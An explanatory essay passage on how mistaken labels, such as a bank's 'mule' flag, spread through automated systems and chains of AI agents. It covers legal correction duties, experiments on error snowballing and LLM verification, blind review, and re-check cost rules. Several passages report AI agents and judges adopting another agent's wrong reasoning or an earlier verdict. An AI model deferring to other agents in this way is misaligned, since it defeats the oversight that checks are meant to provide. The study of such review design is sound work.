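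Article 19 has several gaps. Public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry don't count as recipients, so the duty may not cover the bank's report about Ana. Laws against tipping off suspects can prevent the bank from telling her the report exists. The bank might also argue that "suspected mule" was never inaccurate, because it did suspect her. And although a lender that receives a correction must keep its own data accurate, Article 19 doesn't require it to reconsider a loan it has already refused.

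The US Fair Credit Reporting Act is more specific. If a consumer disputes an entry, the credit bureau must usually investigate within 30 days, notify the company that supplied the entry, and delete or correct anything inaccurate or impossible to verify. If the dispute remains unresolved, the consumer can add a short statement, and the bureau must note the dispute in later reports. The bureau can restore a deleted entry only if the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must then tell the consumer. These rules on restoring entries guard against the kind of update that undid the correction at Proximus.

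The bureau has to notify earlier recipients of a deletion only if the consumer asks and names them, and only if they received the report within the past six months, or within two years if it was for employment. The act generally excludes a company's information about its own dealings with a customer, so a "mule" label that a bank's fraud team passes to its loan team can fall outside these rules. Where the rules apply, a consumer can find out from the bureau who recently obtained her report, but not whom those recipients told.

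## Checking a label again before acting on it

The legal duties to pass on a correction begin only after a wrong label has reached other people. In Ana's case, spending a few minutes reading her tenancy agreement before the freeze would have prevented the harm. But a bank with thousands of labels a week can't spend a few minutes on each one, and a reviewer who sees the label "mule" first may simply agree with it.

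### Where in the chain to check

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how much harder an error is to find after each handoff. They built a chain of four agents that write financial reports. The first takes figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes up the results, and the fourth reviews the report without access to the filings. Immediately after the first step, they altered 346 figures, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40%.

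In one example, the first agent reports Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the third writes about "significant cost headwinds", and the fourth approves the report because it is internally consistent.

The researchers then checked each stage for the planted errors, using both GPT-4o, which had no reference material, and a simple program that had the correct figures.

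| Text examined | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program | Errors found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

By the end, neither method could find 23.7% of the errors. More than half of GPT-4o's decline came at the first handoff, where figures were used in calculations and no longer shown. Even the best model tested on the extracted figures missed 13.0% of the errors, since a cost of $71.2 billion looks plausible to anyone who hasn't seen the filing.

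In a separate experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the chain with another model and added a program that compared figures with reference values. With no check, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end and 16.2% with a check at every handoff.

This comparison overstates the advantage of early checks. The 58.4% mainly reflects that no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it flagged. A bank could send a faulty report back for rewriting. The program also had the right answers to compare with, which a bank wouldn't have because it has no list of who is really a mule.

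#### Do the escape rates multiply?

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for predicting how many errors survive. It multiplies the shares that escaped each of the three checks:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

This figure is a prediction for the chain with checks, so the measured 16.2% is the right comparison. The 23.7% comes from the first experiment, which had no checks between agents, and it includes errors that neither method could find.

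The prediction is still too low. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to figures that the program failed to recognise after agents had rounded or reformatted them. Their counts suggest a more general reason, which is that the three checks tended to miss the same errors because they all compared figures in the same way. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later two caught only about five of the 85 errors that the first had missed. If the checks had missed errors independently, the later two would have caught about 48. Multiplying the checks' escape rates therefore underestimates how many errors get past all three.

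Ana's bank can best make an early check while the reviewer can still see her individual transfers. A reviewer can compare "€1,900 leaves on the first of the month" with a tenancy agreement, but the label "a known mule" gives them little to check. The bank also needs a check after the linking program has run, because the flatmates' labels don't exist before then. The reviewer at that stage should look at each flatmate's own transactions, not at the summary.

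### What the second reviewer should see

Forensic laboratories use a procedure called *linear sequential unmasking* to keep an earlier conclusion from shaping a later one. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features before she looks at the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure also limits which changes she may make afterwards and requires her to document them. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI moved towards this order partly because of the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

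An expanded version applies to other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes its rule that experts start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information, so a pathologist begins with the body. The rule is harder to follow outside a laboratory, and *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it remains unclear how investigators could apply it at crime scenes.

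Only one study has measured how blind re-checks affect firearms examiners' conclusions, according to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*. The odds that a second examiner disagreed were five times as high when she didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. If informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, for example, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. The difference was greater when the first examiner had higher professional status. This suggests that the informed examiners were partly relying on a colleague's conclusion instead of the evidence, though it doesn't prove that the blind examiners were more accurate.

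A reviewer who doesn't know the first decision can still repeat its mistake. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that a second examiner working independently would repeat 19% of missed matches. Examiners who took the test twice missed 8.8% of true matches the first time, so examiners seem about twice as likely to miss a match that a colleague missed as to miss true matches in general, probably because some prints are hard for everyone.

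A blind reviewer of Ana's case would see her transactions and documents, but not her score, her label or the agent's summary. The reviewer could still guess the label if the bank sent only suspicious accounts for review. The bank could prevent this by including accounts that its model had cleared, which random audits would already supply.

#### Blind checks by language models

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of this check for language models in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers them, and then revises the draft. The model can see its draft while it answers the questions in the *joint* form, but in the *factored* form it answers each question separately, without the draft.

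When Llama 65B wrote short biographies, about 56% of its facts were right. The joint form raised this to 61% and the factored form to 64%. Adding a step that compared the new answers with the draft raised it to 71%, so the comparison helped more than hiding the draft did. The biographies also became shorter, with the best version removing on average about half of the wrong facts and about one in 20 of the right ones.

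Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, because models tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained. So "Why does money leave this account on the first of the month?" is better than "Is this customer a mule?"

A model that relies only on its own knowledge may confirm its own errors (*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). To avoid this, *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the checker source documents but not the answer under review. Training a small model this way raised the share of its answers that agreed with the documents from 55% to about 75%. That gain comes from the whole training method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the answer from the checker.

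#### The case for showing the first answer

Hiding the first reviewer's work also hides anything useful in it. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three agents running the small model Qwen3-4B answer medical exam questions separately. They then let each agent revise its answer, varying how much it was told about another agent's answer. The table covers pairs in which exactly one agent was right at first.

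| What the revising agent saw | Wrong answers it corrected | Right answers it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 7% | 98% |
| The other agent's answer | 39% | 80% |
| The other agent's answer and full reasoning | 80% | 42% |

Agents found another agent's full reasoning persuasive whether it was right or wrong. On these figures, showing the full reasoning works better than showing only the answer only if the other agent is right in at least 48% of such disagreements. When agents were told to verify the message in a structured way, they kept more of their right answers but corrected fewer of their wrong ones.

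Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, tested two small, older models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Each model answered 266 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, machine learning and networking, read the other's reasoning, and answered again. Together they corrected 51 of their 66 wrong answers and changed 16 of their 466 right answers to wrong ones.

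That is about three corrections for every new error, but 20 of the corrections came from Phi-3 on cybersecurity, where it had initially answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 88% for Gemma-2. On networking, where Gemma-2 was the stronger model, it corrected five of its wrong answers but changed six right ones to wrong. A third model that judged the revised networking answers was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Gemma-2 on its own. So exchanging reasoning mostly helped the weaker model catch up. Few right answers were lost overall, partly because most were paired with another right answer, whereas the medical experiment looked only at disagreements.

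Brown and colleagues argue against hiding earlier verdicts altogether, because correct notes can fix a judge's mistakes. They would prefer a judge to accept a note only when its own investigation supports it, but they haven't found a reliable way to achieve this. Making the judge cite specific evidence for each requirement reduced harmful reversals only from 18% to 16%, while cutting helpful ones from 30% to 19%. Moving the note from the judge's instructions to the middle of the record of the agent's work helped more, and roughly halved the note's effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues, by contrast, recommend leaving out earlier scores that have no bearing on the task.

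Sequential unmasking can combine the two. The reviewer records her own verdict first, then sees the label and the reasons for it, and explains any change of mind. If the two verdicts differ, the bank knows the case is doubtful and can ask Ana for an explanation. The models in these experiments had to answer without being able to ask for one.

### When a re-check is worth its cost

A simple rule can decide which labels to check again. A re-check is worthwhile if

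cost of the check < chance that the label is wrong × chance that the check catches it × harm avoided

Suppose Ana's bank wants to hold one suspicious transfer for a day. One label in six is wrong, a check catches 60% of the wrong ones, and a needless delay costs the customer €5. A check then saves an average of 1/6 × 0.6 × €5 = €0.50. Half an hour of an analyst's time costs far more than that, at €20, but an automatic search for a tenancy agreement is worth running at €0.05.

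Suppose an air force plans to destroy a building with 150 people inside, one target record in 1,000 is wrong, and a check catches half of the wrong ones. On average, the check saves 0.001 × 0.5 × 150 = 0.075 lives. If it takes $50 of an analyst's time, that is less than $700 per life saved. Delay is a more serious drawback, but it outweighs the benefit only if waiting would lead to more than 0.075 deaths on average. That may be true for a missile launcher about to fire, but it rarely is for a fixed building.

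The rule's result depends on whose harm counts. A wrongful freeze might cost Ana €1,000, which makes a check worth €100, well above its €20 cost. But if each wrongful freeze costs the bank only €50 in complaints, the check is worth €5 to the bank. The bank will then skip it unless a regulator or court makes the bank pay for more of Ana's loss.

The rule also changes which cases analysts should look at first. If the scores are well calibrated, a label with a score of 0.66 has a 34% chance of being wrong, and one with a score of 0.95 has a 5% chance. If acting on either label in error would do the same harm, re-checking the first is worth almost seven times as much. A bank that sends its highest-scoring cases to analysts first will find criminals quickly but catch few of its own labeling mistakes.

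### Expiry dates and new uses

A label that isn't worth checking today may be worth checking in five years. An expiry date makes sure someone reconsiders whether to check it. When the date passes, the record should change to "unverified", not "clear".

The ageing formula for target records can supply the date. If 1% of sites change use each year and an army is willing to accept 5% wrong labels, the records should expire after

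ln(0.95) / ln(0.99) = 5.1 years

If 3% of objects change use each year, the time before a re-check falls to 1.7 years. An army that accepts only 1% wrong labels would have to re-check after one year even at the lower rate of change. The same record can therefore need re-checking at different times for different uses, perhaps after five years for a planning map and after one year for a strike. These intervals assume that the labels were right at the start.

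A label's expiry date should be extended only when someone has examined the feature that can change. At the Minab site, that feature was how people used the building. Analysts looked at the site several times after it had become a school. If each visit to the record had renewed the label, it would have seemed current on the day of the strike. Expiry dates should also be staggered, because if 10,000 records expire in the same month, staff will be tempted to renew them unread.

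A label needs a new check, regardless of its age, before it is used to justify more severe treatment or for a new purpose. Evidence that justifies holding one transfer for a day doesn't justify freezing five accounts, because the possible harm is greater but the evidence is no stronger. Dutch debt collectors used a label for a new purpose when they relied on the "1x1" tick to refuse payment plans.

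A database can enforce rechecking by storing the permitted uses with each label. If the loan team's script requests a label that the bank created for monitoring transactions, the database returns a request for a new check instead of the word "mule". This withholds the label from programs that query the database, but not from an agent that has already copied it into its notes.

### What makes human review real

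Organisations often defend an automated label by saying that a person approves it. How well this protects people depends first on how much time the reviewer has. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets had time to hear whether a voice was male, but not to find out whether the man was a militant. If the number of alerts doubles and the number of staff stays the same, reviewers have half as much time for each case, even though nobody decided to reduce it.

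The reviewer also needs the authority to change the decision. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that anyone overseeing an automated decision must have this authority and the competence to use it, and that the oversight must be more than a token gesture. Formal authority may not be enough if analysts get into trouble for clearing a real criminal but not for freezing an innocent customer's account.

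The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. The rule doesn't explicitly bar the second person from knowing the first one's answer.

Overturn rates can reveal whether a review is real. If 17% of a bank's labels are wrong and reviewers overturn 1%, they are missing at least 16 of every 17 wrong labels. But a healthy-looking rate can mislead. In this invented example, two reviewers each receive 1,000 labels, of which 170 are wrong:

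| | Wrong labels overturned | Right labels overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 102 | 42 | 14.4% |
| Reviewer who picks at random | 24 | 120 | 14.4% |

To tell them apart, the bank can slip in cases whose answers it already knows, or have someone else re-check a sample of both reviewers' decisions blind. The sample should include labels the reviewers upheld. Appeals can't replace these checks because they cover only people who complain.

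### When the score already counts as the decision

Sometimes nobody reviews a label because each organisation treats the decision as the other's. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case, C-634/21, in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave them a poor score. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA explained only in general terms how it calculates scores. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

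Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused a loan in almost every case where the score was poor. The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to demand an explanation from the lender, which generally doesn't know how the credit agency, SCHUFA, calculated the score.

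The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

The right to a review can apply earlier in a chain of labels, where the evidence is. If Ana's bank had bought its 0.71 score from an outside company and froze nearly every account above the cut-off, that company might count as having made the decision about her. The Court didn't set a percentage for how often a bank must follow a score to rely on it "strongly", but how often the bank overturns the score would be good evidence. A bank that departs from the score once in 1,000 cases can hardly claim to decide independently.

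In February 2025, the Court held in case C-203/22 that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make the exception easier to use but would keep the right to human intervention.

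The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers request human intervention whenever a credit assessment *involves* automated processing, so a lender can't avoid the duty by adding a token human step. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead permits more automated decisions, with safeguards, and treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

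### What re-checks cost, and why people drop them

Checks overturn right labels as well as wrong ones. Suppose a bank labels 100 account holders as money mules, and 80 of the labels are right. A check reverses 12 of the 20 wrong labels and four of the right ones. If a wrongful freeze costs €1,000 and a mule who stays active costs victims €4,000, the check prevents €12,000 in losses but causes €16,000. The bank can avoid much of this loss by collecting more evidence after a reversal instead of clearing the account at once.

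A correction can also remove an error without supplying the right information. In about a third of the cases that Singh and Pawar's program caught, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but did not add the right one. If a bank deletes "mule" and records nothing else, Ana's transfers remain unexplained, and the model will flag them again next month. To prevent this, the reviewer has to record "collects rent for a shared flat" where the model can use it.

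Delay matters most in fraud, since stolen money can leave an account within the hour. The bank can therefore act before checking, if the action is small and temporary. It could hold only the suspect sum and release it after 48 hours unless someone has completed a check. If the analysts are too busy to check, Ana gets her money back, whereas an ordinary freeze would leave her locked out.

Too many warnings wear people down. A system can reduce the number by raising an alert only when the doubt and the possible harm together justify someone's time. A ten-year-old record would then trigger a warning when an officer adds it to a strike list, but not when a planner opens it on a map.

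The hardest problem is that organisations tend to drop checks when they are busiest, which is also when they are likely to make the most mistakes. HMRC dropped its payroll check, and American commanders bypassed the warnings on old target records. Requiring senior approval did not help in the American case, because the senior officers were the ones in a hurry.

One remedy is to keep a simpler check ready for busy periods. When HMRC later ran a simpler payroll check on the claimants whose payments it had stopped, it still cleared 22% of them. Another is to act on only as many cases as staff can check. If staff can examine 500 cases a week, the organisation stops 500 payments a week and keeps paying the other claimants until staff reach their cases.
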